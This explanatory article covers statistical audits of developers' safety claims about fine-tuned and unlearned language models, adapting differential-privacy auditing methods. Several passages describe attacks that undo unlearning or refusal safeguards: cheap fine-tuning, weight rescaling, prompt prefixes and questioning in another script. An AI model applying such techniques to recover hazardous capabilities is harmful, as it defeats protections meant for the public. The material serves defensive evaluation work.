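# Hypothesis-testing audits for claimed safety guarantees of fine-tuning and unlearning

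## Safety claims about altered models, and the idea of auditing them

A safety audit of an altered language model tests a claim the developer has made about it, such as that certain training data no longer influences the model, that it has lost a dangerous ability, or that it will still refuse harmful requests after someone trains it further. The auditor tries to disprove the claim, using a test that has only a small, known chance of rejecting a true claim. The approach comes from privacy research. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), researchers have audited mathematical privacy guarantees this way since 2013. How well it works for safety claims is much less settled, mostly because safety claims tend to be vaguer.

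An experiment from September 2026 illustrates what an auditor faces. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied RMU, which is meant to make a model forget hazardous material by altering its internal representations, to the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the effect with WMDP, which *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes as 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The model's score on the cybersecurity questions fell from 44.2% to 25.9%, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test covering 57 subjects, barely changed.

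If a developer published those figures and announced that its model had lost its knowledge of cyberattacks, an outsider might well believe a claim that the figures don't establish. Ataee and Triantafillou gave the model a small, fixed amount of further training, and its accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions rose again by about 27 percentage points on average. The model may have kept the knowledge all along or learned it afresh, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which.

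The fall to 25.9% is also hard to interpret. WMDP comes with a collection of texts for the model to forget, and *SHRED* (2026) reports a rough check of how far the questions depend on those texts. A longer keyword from the correct answer appeared somewhere in the collection for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of those matches were coincidental. So a developer could remove every trace of the texts and still have a model that answers many of the questions. A score at chance can also come from general damage to the model. Four of the twelve methods that Ataee and Triantafillou tested reached chance but also wrecked the model's general abilities.

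### What developers do to a model, and what they claim afterwards

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and takes far less computation than the original training. One use is refusal training, in which the examples pair harmful requests with refusals so that the model learns to decline such requests. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model for their own purposes.

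A model may be able to do what it refuses to do. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026 and found it highly capable in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with the separate biological filters around the model switched off, rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The update made the model less willing to answer, which is different from removing its biological knowledge.

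Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model. The developer divides the training data into a forget set, which is to be removed, and a retain set, which stays. The straightforward solution is to train a new model on the retain set alone. This takes too much compute for large models, so most methods modify the existing model to try to approximate the one retraining would have produced.

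Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the word "unlearning" covers at least two different tasks. One is removing data, where the target is the model that would have resulted if the forget set had never been in the training data. That model may still do well on the forget set. For example, if a model has learned to recognise circles from hundreds of them, retraining it without two of the circles leaves it just as good at recognising circles, so removing those two correctly requires almost no change to the model.

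The other goal is to remove a capability or a concept. Here the forget set is only a sample of the relevant examples, and the target is a model that was trained on none of them. The choice of goal changes which test an auditor needs. A membership test, which tries to guess whether a given example was in the training data, suits a claim that data has been removed but not a claim that a dangerous capability has been removed. The test might find no trace of the texts in the forget set even though the model retains everything they taught.

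In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs, and show that neither ensures the other. A model retrained without a certain phone number might still produce it from what it has learned about phone numbers in general, and a model behind an output filter may still contain all the information the filter blocks.

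In practice, unlearning and refusal training can differ very little. One unlearning method examined in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. Chen and colleagues also tested a public model that its makers had tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. On 35 questions, the original model's answers overlapped with the correct ones at a score of 0.97 out of 1, and the altered model's at 0.57. Adding a fixed prefix to the prompt, with no access to the weights, raised the altered model's score to 0.78. This suggests that a fair amount of the knowledge had been suppressed rather than removed, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because Chen and colleagues kept only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. With questions chosen that way, almost any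 change of wording might have raised the score a little.

A broader survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), similarly found no method that makes a large language model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. It covers work up to the middle of 2026 and concentrates on methods that adjust a model's weights by gradient-based training.

### Testing a claim: the example of a coin

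Testing a coin is a simple example of the statistics behind an audit. Suppose a mint says that a coin is fair, but a sceptic suspects that it favours heads and can test it only by tossing it.

A hypothesis test starts with a null hypothesis, which here is the assumption that the mint is right and the coin is fair. Before tossing the coin, the sceptic chooses a rule for rejecting that assumption, such as getting 59 or more heads in 100 tosses. A fair coin gives that many heads about 4.4% of the time, so the sceptic will wrongly reject an honest mint's claim at that rate. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is called a Type I error. The significance level is the highest rate of Type I errors the tester will accept, often 5%.

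The sceptic can also make the opposite mistake and let a false claim stand, which is a Type II error. Power is the probability of avoiding it. It depends on how false the claim is and on how much data the sceptic collects:

| True chance of heads | Tosses | Heads needed to reject fairness | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 59 | about 62% |
| 55% | 100 | 59 | about 24% |
| 55% | 1,000 | 527 | about 93% |

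With 100 tosses, then, the sceptic will usually miss a coin that lands heads 55% of the time.

A confidence interval adds an estimate of how unfair the coin might be. If 62 of the 100 tosses come up heads, the 95% interval for the true chance of heads runs from about 52% to about 72%. (Intervals built this way contain the true value at least 95% of the time.) The interval excludes 50%, so the sceptic can reject fairness. With 57 heads, the interval runs from about 47% to 67%. The sceptic can't reject fairness, but a coin that lands heads 64% of the time would be about as compatible with the result as a fair one. The tosses therefore don't justify reporting that the coin "passed" and is fair.

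In an audit, the null hypothesis is usually that the developer's claim is true. A Type I error is then the rejection of a true claim, and power is the probability of rejecting a false one.

These audits depend on testing the right hypothesis. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, describes a natural-looking test that compares a model's outputs with those of a reference model retrained without the forget set. The model fails if the two differ by more than chance would explain. Models retrained from scratch without the data also failed this test, because details such as the batch size had differed between training runs. The calculation was correct, but matching one particular reference model is a stronger condition than having no trace of the data. Ribero's alternative tests whether the model is closer to the retrained model or to the original, and the models retrained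 without the data passed.

### What a privacy audit does, and what its failure means

Differential privacy guarantees that a training procedure will produce nearly the same model whether or not any one person's record is in the data. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets how similar the models must be, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. An auditor tests the guarantee by running the procedure many times, sometimes with a chosen record and sometimes without it, and attacking each resulting model by trying to tell whether the record was included. If the attack succeeds more often than the guarantee permits, the guarantee is false. The audit produces a lower bound, a value that the true ε exceeds with a stated level of confidence. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) explains that if this bound is above the claimed ε, the procedure violates its guarantee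 at that confidence level.

Proven guarantees still need testing because people make mistakes in proofs and in code. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited a published training method with a claimed ε of 0.21 and showed that the true value was above 2.79. A coding error had made the protective noise far too small. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, checked 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. Their method inspects the running code rather than relying only on attacks from outside.

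These audits can refute a guarantee but can't confirm one. Tramèr and colleagues added a single mislabelled image to the training data for their attack. The privacy guarantee covers every image anyone could add, so one image that violates it is enough to refute it. They point out that if their attack had failed, that would not have confirmed the model's privacy, since some other image might have worked better.

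An auditor with a poor attack is worse off than the coin sceptic. With enough tosses, the sceptic will detect any bias, however slight, but repeating a poor attack even a million times only gives the auditor a more precise estimate of how poorly that attack performs.

The same thing happens with unlearned models, and the results can be misleading. When Ataee and Triantafillou tried to restore the forgotten knowledge by further training, models unlearned with three of the methods that had damaged the whole model regained at most 1.2 percentage points. They regained so little because there was little working model left to revive, but by that number alone they would rank among the most secure models in the study.

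### Why the method does not carry over automatically

Differential privacy claims are unusually convenient to refute because they give a mathematical guarantee, with a numerical bound, that holds against every possible adversary. An auditor can therefore use any attack without having to argue that it was fair. Most safety claims include no such bound and leave the covered adversaries unspecified.

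Thinking Machines, which released two open-weight models in 2026, is more careful than many developers. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes reducing dangerous capabilities through data selection or later training as an open research question. The company commissioned tests from four outside organisations and ran its own fine-tuning study to bring out the worst the models could do. It concluded that release was unlikely to add "material risk" beyond that of existing open models. This may well be right, but it's hard to say what result would prove it wrong, because there is no set threshold for how much added risk counts as material.

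Leaving the adversary unspecified is probably the harder problem. No developer can promise that a removed capability will never return, because someone with enough data and computing power could train it back into the model or build another model from scratch. A sensible claim therefore covers only adversaries with a limited budget, and an attack that exceeds that budget does not refute the claim.

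The result of even a cheap attack can be ambiguous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied protein language models trained on data that had been filtered to remove viral proteins. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited this safeguard to justify releasing their weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, but fine-tuning on sequences from the missing viral families restored the lost performance. The computing time for this cost about 80 US dollars even for the largest models.

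These models had no hidden memory of the filtered sequences to recover. So the 27 points regained in the Llama experiment don't, by themselves, show that the model still held the forgotten knowledge. They would be strong evidence against a claim that nobody can easily restore the ability, but much weaker evidence against a claim that the data is gone. To test the second claim, an auditor would need to know how quickly a model that had never seen the material learns it.

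One kind of unlearning claim does resemble differential privacy. Some methods formally guarantee, again with an ε, that the altered model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. Privacy audits carry over most directly to these guarantees. However, Bogen and colleagues observe that nearly all such methods were developed for conventional machine learning and do not transfer readily to generative models. Developers who claim to have removed something from a chatbot will therefore rarely be able to state an ε.

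## How a privacy audit turns an attack into a lower bound

To state the guarantee of differential privacy exactly, call the training algorithm M, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in whether they contain a certain example. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets (in either order) and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

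The output is normally the trained model, and the probabilities come from randomness in the training, mainly noise the algorithm adds on purpose. Leaving δ aside, no kind of model may be more than e^ε times as likely to result when the example is in the training data as when it is left out. That factor is 1.2 at ε = 0.21, 2.7 at ε = 1 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8, so the guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. The δ term allows for rare failures. An algorithm that publishes its whole dataset once in 100,000 runs, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with δ = 0.00001, which is why developers keep δ tiny.

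### The guessing game

Auditors turn this definition into a guessing game called membership inference. A coin toss decides whether the example goes into the training data. The adversary, who knows the example, then examines the trained model and guesses "in" or "out". The true-positive rate (TPR) is how often the adversary guesses "in" when the example was in, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is how often the adversary guesses "in" when the example was out.

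Now let S be the set of all models for which this adversary would guess "in". Then P[M(D) ∈ S] is the TPR, P[M(D′) ∈ S] is the FPR, and the definition becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

If δ = 0, dividing both sides by the FPR and taking the natural logarithm gives

ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR)

The definition covers every possible S, so the bound holds however the adversary makes its guesses. A poor attack gives a low but valid bound. Guesses of "out" give another bound by the same argument, and the auditor can use the larger one. If δ is not zero, the auditor subtracts it from the TPR before dividing. Audits of formal unlearning guarantees use the same inequality, with an unlearned model and a retrained one in place of the two models here.

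*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes et al., 2023) describes the same limit in terms of statistical power. The adversary tests the null hypothesis that the example was out. The FPR is the significance level of that test and the TPR is its power. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, an adversary who tests at the 5% level can have a power of at most 13.6%. The auditor then uses the adversary's record in a second hypothesis test, which tests the developer's ε.

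### From counts to a bound

The auditor has to estimate the adversary's true rates by playing the game many times. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the example and 1,000 without it, and the adversary guesses "in" for 500 of the first group and 50 of the second. The observed rates are 50% and 5%, and ln(0.50/0.05) is about 2.3.

Some of that could be luck, so 2.3 is an estimate and not yet a lower bound. Tramèr and colleagues give an extreme case: an attack that guesses "in" just once, and happens to be right, has an observed FPR of zero and would seem to prove that ε is infinite. To rule this out, auditors usually use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which come directly from the binomial distribution. The lower limit for the TPR is the rate at which 500 or more successes in 1,000 would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is 46.9%. The upper limit for the FPR, found in the same way, is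 6.5%. Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 95% confidence, and

ε ≥ ln(0.469 / 0.065) ≈ 2.0

This refutes a claim that ε is 1. A claim of 2.1 would survive, even though the auditor's best single estimate is 2.3.

The number of trials also puts a ceiling on the bound. Here is the most that an auditor can establish with an attack that never makes a mistake:

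| Models trained per side | Lower limit for TPR | Upper limit for FPR | Largest possible bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.8% | 52.2% | 0 |
| 10 | 69.2% | 30.8% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 0.37% | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 0.037% | 7.9 |

With five models per side, a perfect record proves nothing at all. Five correct answers out of five are compatible with a true rate below 50%, and five avoided false alarms are compatible with an FPR above 50%. After that, each tenfold increase in the number of models raises the ceiling by about 2.3. *UniAud* (2025) states the general rule, that the largest bound an auditor can obtain is the one for all-correct guesses and depends on the number of observations. (Safety tests with few trials run into the same problem.)

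The ceiling is a serious obstacle because developers often claim large values of ε. To refute a claim of ε = 8, an auditor with a perfect attack would need about 11,000 models on each side. Training that many is feasible for a small image classifier, but not for a language model that costs millions of dollars to train once.

### Trade-off functions

An auditor who knows more about the algorithm can use fewer runs. Nasr and colleagues use trade-off functions, which give the lowest false-negative rate that any adversary could achieve at each false-positive rate. This describes an algorithm's privacy more fully than a single pair of numbers, ε and δ. If the algorithm adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to protect the data, a single parameter μ determines the whole trade-off function. Telling the two kinds of model apart is then as hard as telling whether a number came from a bell curve centred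 on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1.

A claim about ε with a tiny δ concerns very rare events, which an auditor would need a huge number of runs to see. If the noise is Gaussian, the auditor can instead estimate the privacy parameter μ from common events and calculate how often the rare ones occur. Nasr and colleagues compare this to estimating the mean and variance of a bell curve from a few samples and then inferring the tails. With an adversary who sees every update during training, they needed only two training runs to get estimates close to the theoretical ε, and they found bugs that earlier audits had missed.

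However, translating μ into ε assumes that the noise has the form the developer described, and an auditor looking for bugs can't take that for granted. If the noise has some other form, the auditor may still have good grounds for rejecting the Gaussian claim, but the ε calculated from μ could be wrong.

### One training run with many canaries

In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) showed how to audit an algorithm by training a single model. The auditor prepares many examples, called canaries, and tosses a separate coin for each one to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training on the included canaries and any ordinary data, the auditor scores every canary by how strongly the model seems to reflect it. The auditor then guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.

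This needs justification, because the Clopper-Pearson calculation above requires independent trials and the guesses all depend on the same model. Treating all m canaries as one change to the dataset would avoid that requirement, but the resulting bound would be far too loose to be useful, because differential privacy allows a change of m examples to alter the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^(mε).

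The solution of Steinke and colleagues relies on the coin tosses being independent. Before the adversary sees the model, the odds that a particular canary was included are even. If δ = 0, seeing the model can shift those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so the probability that a guess is right is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or about 73% at ε = 1. This limit applies to each guess whatever the outcome of the others. Overall, the adversary can therefore do no better than if each guess were independently right with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

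The audit is then much like the sceptic's test of a coin, with this biased coin in place of a fair one. Suppose the adversary makes 100 guesses and gets 75 right. Taken at face value, 75% accuracy corresponds to an ε of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. To allow for luck, the auditor finds the bias at which 75 or more heads would occur 5% of the time, about 66.9%. The lower bound at 95% confidence is therefore ln(0.669/0.331), or about 0.7. So 75 correct guesses refute a claimed ε of 0.5 but not a claimed ε of 1. The number of guesses still limits the bound, since even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would give only about 3.5.

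Steinke and colleagues tried this with 5,000 canaries on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images. They audited DP-SGD, the usual algorithm for private training, which limits each example's contribution to an update and then adds noise. The audit was white-box, meaning the auditor could see every intermediate version of the model.

| Theoretical ε | Lower bound from one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
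| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

At ε = 8, the canaries lowered the model's accuracy only slightly, from 78% without an audit to 76%. But the bounds are loose enough to miss a big error. If a developer claimed an ε of 2 for an algorithm whose real value was 4, an audit that returned a lower bound of 1.8 would not refute the claim.

Even these figures are somewhat too high. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which they acknowledge should lower the stated confidence. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* reproduced the experiment and corrected for this choice. The corrected bound was 34% lower at a theoretical ε of 1 and 13% lower at 8. Correction lowered the bounds from a later one-run method that uses trade-off functions by about as much, although they remained the tighter of the two.

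### What makes a good canary

The canaries in the CIFAR-10 experiment were artificial updates, not images. The auditor inserted them directly into the training process, each affecting a single weight of the model, because such updates are very easy to detect. The formal guarantee covers these canaries, but they are unlike anything in a real dataset.

For language models, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, looked for canaries that resemble ordinary text. A canary has to be unusual enough to have a detectable effect on the model, but if it is too strange, the model may fail to learn it, especially when the developer uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. They asked a language model to write texts like those in the private dataset, but with more randomness in its word choice. The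 results are odd but mostly readable. Because no private data goes into the canaries, the auditor can inspect them freely and repeat them in the training data without exposing anyone.

One audit fine-tuned Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, on company emails and compared 3,000 canaries that were in the training data with 3,000 that were not. Each canary's score was the increase in its log-probability from the original model to the fine-tuned one. Subtracting the original model's value corrects for the fact that some texts are more predictable than others for any model. These canaries gave stronger attacks on LoRA fine-tuning than earlier designs did. The more weights the fine-tuning could change, the more random the best canaries were.

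Mitchell and colleagues also audited synthetic data, which some developers release in place of a model trained on private records. They fine-tuned another model on the synthetic texts and tested it for the original canaries. This test was more sensitive than searching for copied phrases, because a canary can slightly shift the wording of a whole dataset without appearing in it.

### Where one-run audits fall short

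One-run audits cannot detect some privacy failures. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) shows this with three toy algorithms that have no privacy in the formal sense (their ε is infinite). In a one-run audit, even the best possible adversary does little better than chance against them.

- "Name and Shame" picks one record at random and publishes it. The adversary learns everything about that record and nothing about the others, but a convincing audit needs many guesses.
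- "All or Nothing" publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. A single run will probably show nothing.
- "XOR" takes a list of zeros and ones and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knew all the entries but one could work out the last. The one-run adversary doesn't know the other entries, because the auditor has randomised them too.

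The problem with XOR, which Keinan and colleagues call interference, is the most important one for DP-SGD because each update adds up the contributions of many examples. They audited a simplified version of DP-SGD with 1,000 weights and a theoretical ε of 2. The average lower bound was 0.49 with one canary per weight and 0.62 with eight, because the benefit of having more canaries to choose from outweighed the extra interference. They also propose telling the adversary after each guess whether that canary was included, so that it can subtract the canary's effect before the next guess. They prove that this is statistically valid, and it raised the bounds in a one-step version of DP-SGD.

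Other improvements concern the calculation. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* that the original method wastes information when the adversary guesses only about the canaries it is surest of. The adversary's single most confident guess among a very large number of canaries should almost certainly be right, but the original calculation treats it like any other guess. Their method corrects this by calculating how accurate the most confident guesses should be under the claimed guarantee. The original method also includes a penalty that grows with the number of canaries times δ. In one test with δ = 0.01, the original method gave no meaningful bound once there were more than 100 canaries, while the new method came close to the true value.

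Xiang and colleagues get tight results from one run, but Keinan and colleagues prove that one run is often not enough. As far as I can tell, the difference comes from the algorithms.

Xiang and colleagues get their tight results for mechanisms that add noise to each entry separately, where interference can't arise. Keinan and colleagues prove that one run is enough for algorithms of that kind. On DP-SGD, the new method beats the earlier ones but doesn't fully close the gap.

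A better attack also tightens the bound. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) reports that stronger membership inference alone raises the bound up to threefold in some cases. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gets tighter bounds by using the canaries' scores directly instead of turning each into a guess of "in" or "out", but it relies on a conjecture that the scores follow a bell curve when there are enough of them.

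### Auditing a model after training

Even a one-run audit needs the developer's cooperation, because someone has to put the canaries into the training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of a finished model. The auditor collects some texts known to be in the training data, such as Wikipedia pages from before the model's training date, and some known not to be, such as texts written later. The adversary then uses the model to try to tell the two groups apart.

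The groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. If the included books all date from before 2020 and the excluded ones from after 2023, an adversary could sort them by vocabulary and topic without looking at the model. A naive audit would then report a privacy leak even in an algorithm that produces the same output regardless of its data.

To correct for this, the auditor estimates each example's propensity score, which is the probability that it belongs to the training group given only its content. One correction assumes the worst case for every example. If the scores all lie between 0.2 and 0.8, it subtracts ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.4, from the bound on ε, which often reduces the bound to zero. The other correction uses each example's own score. It discards correct guesses at random, more often when the content alone made membership easy to predict.

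In a test on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, the example-by-example correction removed more than half of the apparent leak, as measured by μ. After 150 passes through the fine-tuning data, the uncorrected audit gave a μ of 1.86, which corresponds to a best possible accuracy of about 82% in the guessing game. The corrected bounds were between 0.67 and 0.76, or roughly 63% to 65% accuracy.

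Sometimes the included and excluded texts are so easy to distinguish that no correction can make the audit useful. When the researchers used a company's emails as the included texts and a separate collection of spam as the excluded ones, the corrected bound was zero. The propensity scores are also only estimates. If they understate the difference between the groups, the audit can report a violation when the developer's guarantee holds. The auditor can look for evidence of this error but can't rule it out. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) reports bounds as good as those from altered training data, but for a narrower guarantee that protects only the labels attached to examples. If the developer will cooperate, random canaries are safer.

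### White-box and black-box audits

The bound depends heavily on how much the auditor can see, even for the same algorithm. In their white-box audits of DP-SGD, Steinke and colleagues could watch every update and insert artificial ones. In their black-box audits, which they call the weakest setting, they could only add images to the training data and examine the final model.

White-box bounds improved as the number of canaries grew, up to a point, and adding ordinary training data had no visible effect on them. Black-box bounds were best at an intermediate number of canaries, because too few gave too little evidence for a high bound and the model lacked the capacity to memorise too many. Adding ordinary training data made the black-box bounds much looser, which is a drawback because any useful model needs such data.

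Steinke and colleagues offer two explanations. Hiding the intermediate steps may protect the data, so that the theoretical ε overstates what a black-box adversary can learn, or the existing black-box attacks may be weak. As evidence for the second explanation, Xiang and colleagues cite work that used specially designed canaries to show that hiding the intermediate steps did not strengthen DP-SGD's guarantee. That result concerns the worst case, though, and typical data may well be safer.

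An auditor can legitimately use white-box access to refute a claim of differential privacy. The standard guarantee for DP-SGD covers an adversary who sees every update, so a white-box attack that breaks it shows the claim is false even if the developer releases only the final model. A low bound from a black-box attack is much harder to interpret, because the auditor usually can't tell whether the bound is low because the algorithm protects the data or because the attack is weak.

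### Errors that audits have caught

Black-box access can still be enough to refute a privacy claim when the claim is badly wrong. The audit by Tramèr and colleagues that refuted a claimed ε of 0.21 used only the final model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts an example's label. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabelled image. The adversary guessed "in" whenever the loss on that image was below 2.64. It guessed "in" for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it.

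A claimed ε of 0.21 allows the TPR to be at most about 1.23 times the FPR, apart from δ, but the observed ratio was 28. Tramèr and colleagues allowed less than a one in ten billion chance of error, so their intervals were wide, with a TPR of at least 4.49% and an FPR of at most 0.27%. The resulting lower bound on ε was still 2.79. They note that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim at 99% confidence.

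To choose the attack, they tried 25 images, training 1,000 models for each, and picked the image that worked best. They then trained 2,000 more models to choose the loss threshold. They excluded all of these models from the final count, because an attack tends to look better than it is on the data used to select it.

The coding error weakened the noise by dividing by the batch size twice. Private training limits how much each image can contribute to an update and sets the noise accordingly. The code averaged over a batch of images before applying the limit, which already divided each contribution by the batch size. The developers then divided by the batch size again when calculating the noise, so with batches of 4,096 images, the noise was 4,096 times too small. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar mistakes in other software.

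An attack like this can show that something is wrong without showing where. Cebere and colleagues avoid that problem in their audit of 12 privacy libraries by looking inside the program, an approach they call grey-box. They run the program on one dataset and record the output of every step that adds noise. Then they run it on a dataset that differs by one record, with the same random numbers, and force the noisy steps to return the recorded outputs. Everything outside those steps should now be identical in both runs. If anything differs, private data has leaked into a part of the program that was supposed to be independent of it. They also check whether the data entering each noisy step changes between runs by more than the limit used to set the noise.

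Many of the errors they found were mundane:

- Diffprivlib, IBM's library, calculated the noise for linear regression from the lower limit of a variable's range and ignored the upper limit.
- SmartNoise SDK removed extreme values from a dataset and then used the original data anyway.
- MOSTLY AI's software applied two noisy steps that each used up the full privacy budget but counted only one, so the true ε could be twice the reported one.
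- Opacus, a library for training neural networks, used the exact size of the dataset in its calculations, although under its own definition of privacy the size is secret. This matters mainly for small datasets.

One of the bugs made the reported privacy loss too high instead of too low, so not every error of this kind puts people's data at risk. But Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first bug in each implementation they tested, so there may be more. They found no violations in several libraries, including Google's and OpenDP. However, they tried only certain datasets and code paths, and they could easily have missed a bug that appears once in 10,000 runs.

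## Writing a safety claim so that it can be refuted

A developer who says "the model has unlearned hazardous biology" has not specified a bound or an adversary. Someone has to supply these and several other details before an audit can begin, and the same model can pass or fail depending on what they choose.

### What the claim has to fix

The choice of what to measure can change which safeguard does better. Random guessing should score 25% on WMDP's four-option biology questions, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore used 868 questions that other language models could not guess from the options alone, and a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side. Filtering hazardous text out of the training data did better on the second test, while circuit breaking, which trains a model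 to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, did better on the first.

The threshold should be somewhat above chance, because an attack can teach a model to take tests without teaching it biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that some of their attacks did this, since those attacks worked on the multiple-choice test but failed on the other test.

The claim must also name the adversaries and their budget, because "robust to fine-tuning" could refer to very different amounts of training. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that no tested unlearning method withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning with 8 examples per step. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models for 10,000 steps with 16 examples per step, which is 100 times as much data.

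Besides the number of fine-tuning steps, a budget should specify whether the adversary may alter the weights before training starts, and with what resources. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) took a small language model that had unlearned a task and rescaled its weights without changing any of its outputs. In a single paired comparison, this cut the fine-tuning needed to restore the task from 280 steps to 25.

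The claim should also state how the adversary may question the model. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) made a model forget a set of invented facts in English. The model then passed a standard test of forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Roman letters, but failed when asked about the same facts in Hindi script.

A safety claim should require the released model to remain useful, because otherwise a developer could satisfy the claim by making the model useless. In one comparison in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), the only earlier method that passed the forgetting test on a 3-billion-parameter model did so because the model had collapsed. The claim should also require the model to remain useful after an attack, since an attacker gains little from a model that answers multiple-choice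 questions correctly but can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

A claim may concern one released model or the procedure that produced it. For a procedure, Rosati and colleagues note that a guarantee could hold for every model it produces, on average, or with a stated probability. Attack results can also vary randomly between runs. If nine attack runs end at 26% accuracy and a tenth ends at 60%, the average is 29.4%, which satisfies a ceiling of 30% even though a real attacker would keep the model that reached 60%.

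The last choice is the reference model. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) measures the problem Ribero described, in which honestly retrained models fail a strict comparison with another retrained model. The experiment removed ten images from the training data of a small image classifier. At ε = 0.1, the test always rejected models retrained with half as many training steps, but rejected models unlearned by pruning, a crude method, only 10% of the time. Ribero's alternative test found the pruned models closer to the original model than to the retrained one.

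The strict test therefore rejected the valid procedure and mostly passed the bad one. A better null hypothesis might be that the unlearned model matches some model retrained without the data, whatever the training settings, but *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* describes a practical test of this as an open problem. The paper's alternative is easier to run but lenient, because an unlearned model passes if it is even slightly closer to the retrained model than to the original.

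### One vague claim, rewritten

Here is one way to complete the claim about hazardous biology. The numbers are illustrative, though the budget is close to the one O'Brien and colleagues used.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of correct answers to English four-option biology questions, drawn from a pool screened for guessable ones |
| Threshold | At most 30% |
| Adversary | Has the weights and may rescale or fine-tune them, but has no access to the test questions and may not put relevant texts in the prompt |
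| Budget | 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) in total, split over up to four runs, keeping the best |
| Usefulness | The released and attacked models each score within 2 points of the original on general knowledge outside biology |
| Randomness | This released model, averaged over the random choices in the attack |
| Reference | A model of the same size trained without the hazardous texts, after the same attack |

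Write θ for the released weights and A(θ) for the model that an attack A produces from them. Provided the released model meets the usefulness condition, the null hypothesis is

H₀: for every permitted attack A, E[accuracy of A(θ)] ≤ 30%

where E is the average over the attack's random choices. The auditor refutes the claim by finding one permitted attack whose average is above 30%, with enough data to rule out luck. The reference model shows whether the ceiling was realistic. If a model that never saw the hazardous texts also exceeds 30% after the same attack, then even perfect removal of those texts would not have made the claim true.

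This claim puts an upper bound on the model's capability. A developer might instead have meant that the model is indistinguishable from a retrained one, or that it will keep refusing dangerous requests. Differential privacy has several properties that make it convenient to audit, and each of these three claims shares different ones.

### Indistinguishability from retraining

Let A now stand for the training algorithm, D for the training data, F for the forget set and U for the unlearning algorithm. U is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set F and every set S of possible models,

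P[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[R(D without F) ∈ S] + δ

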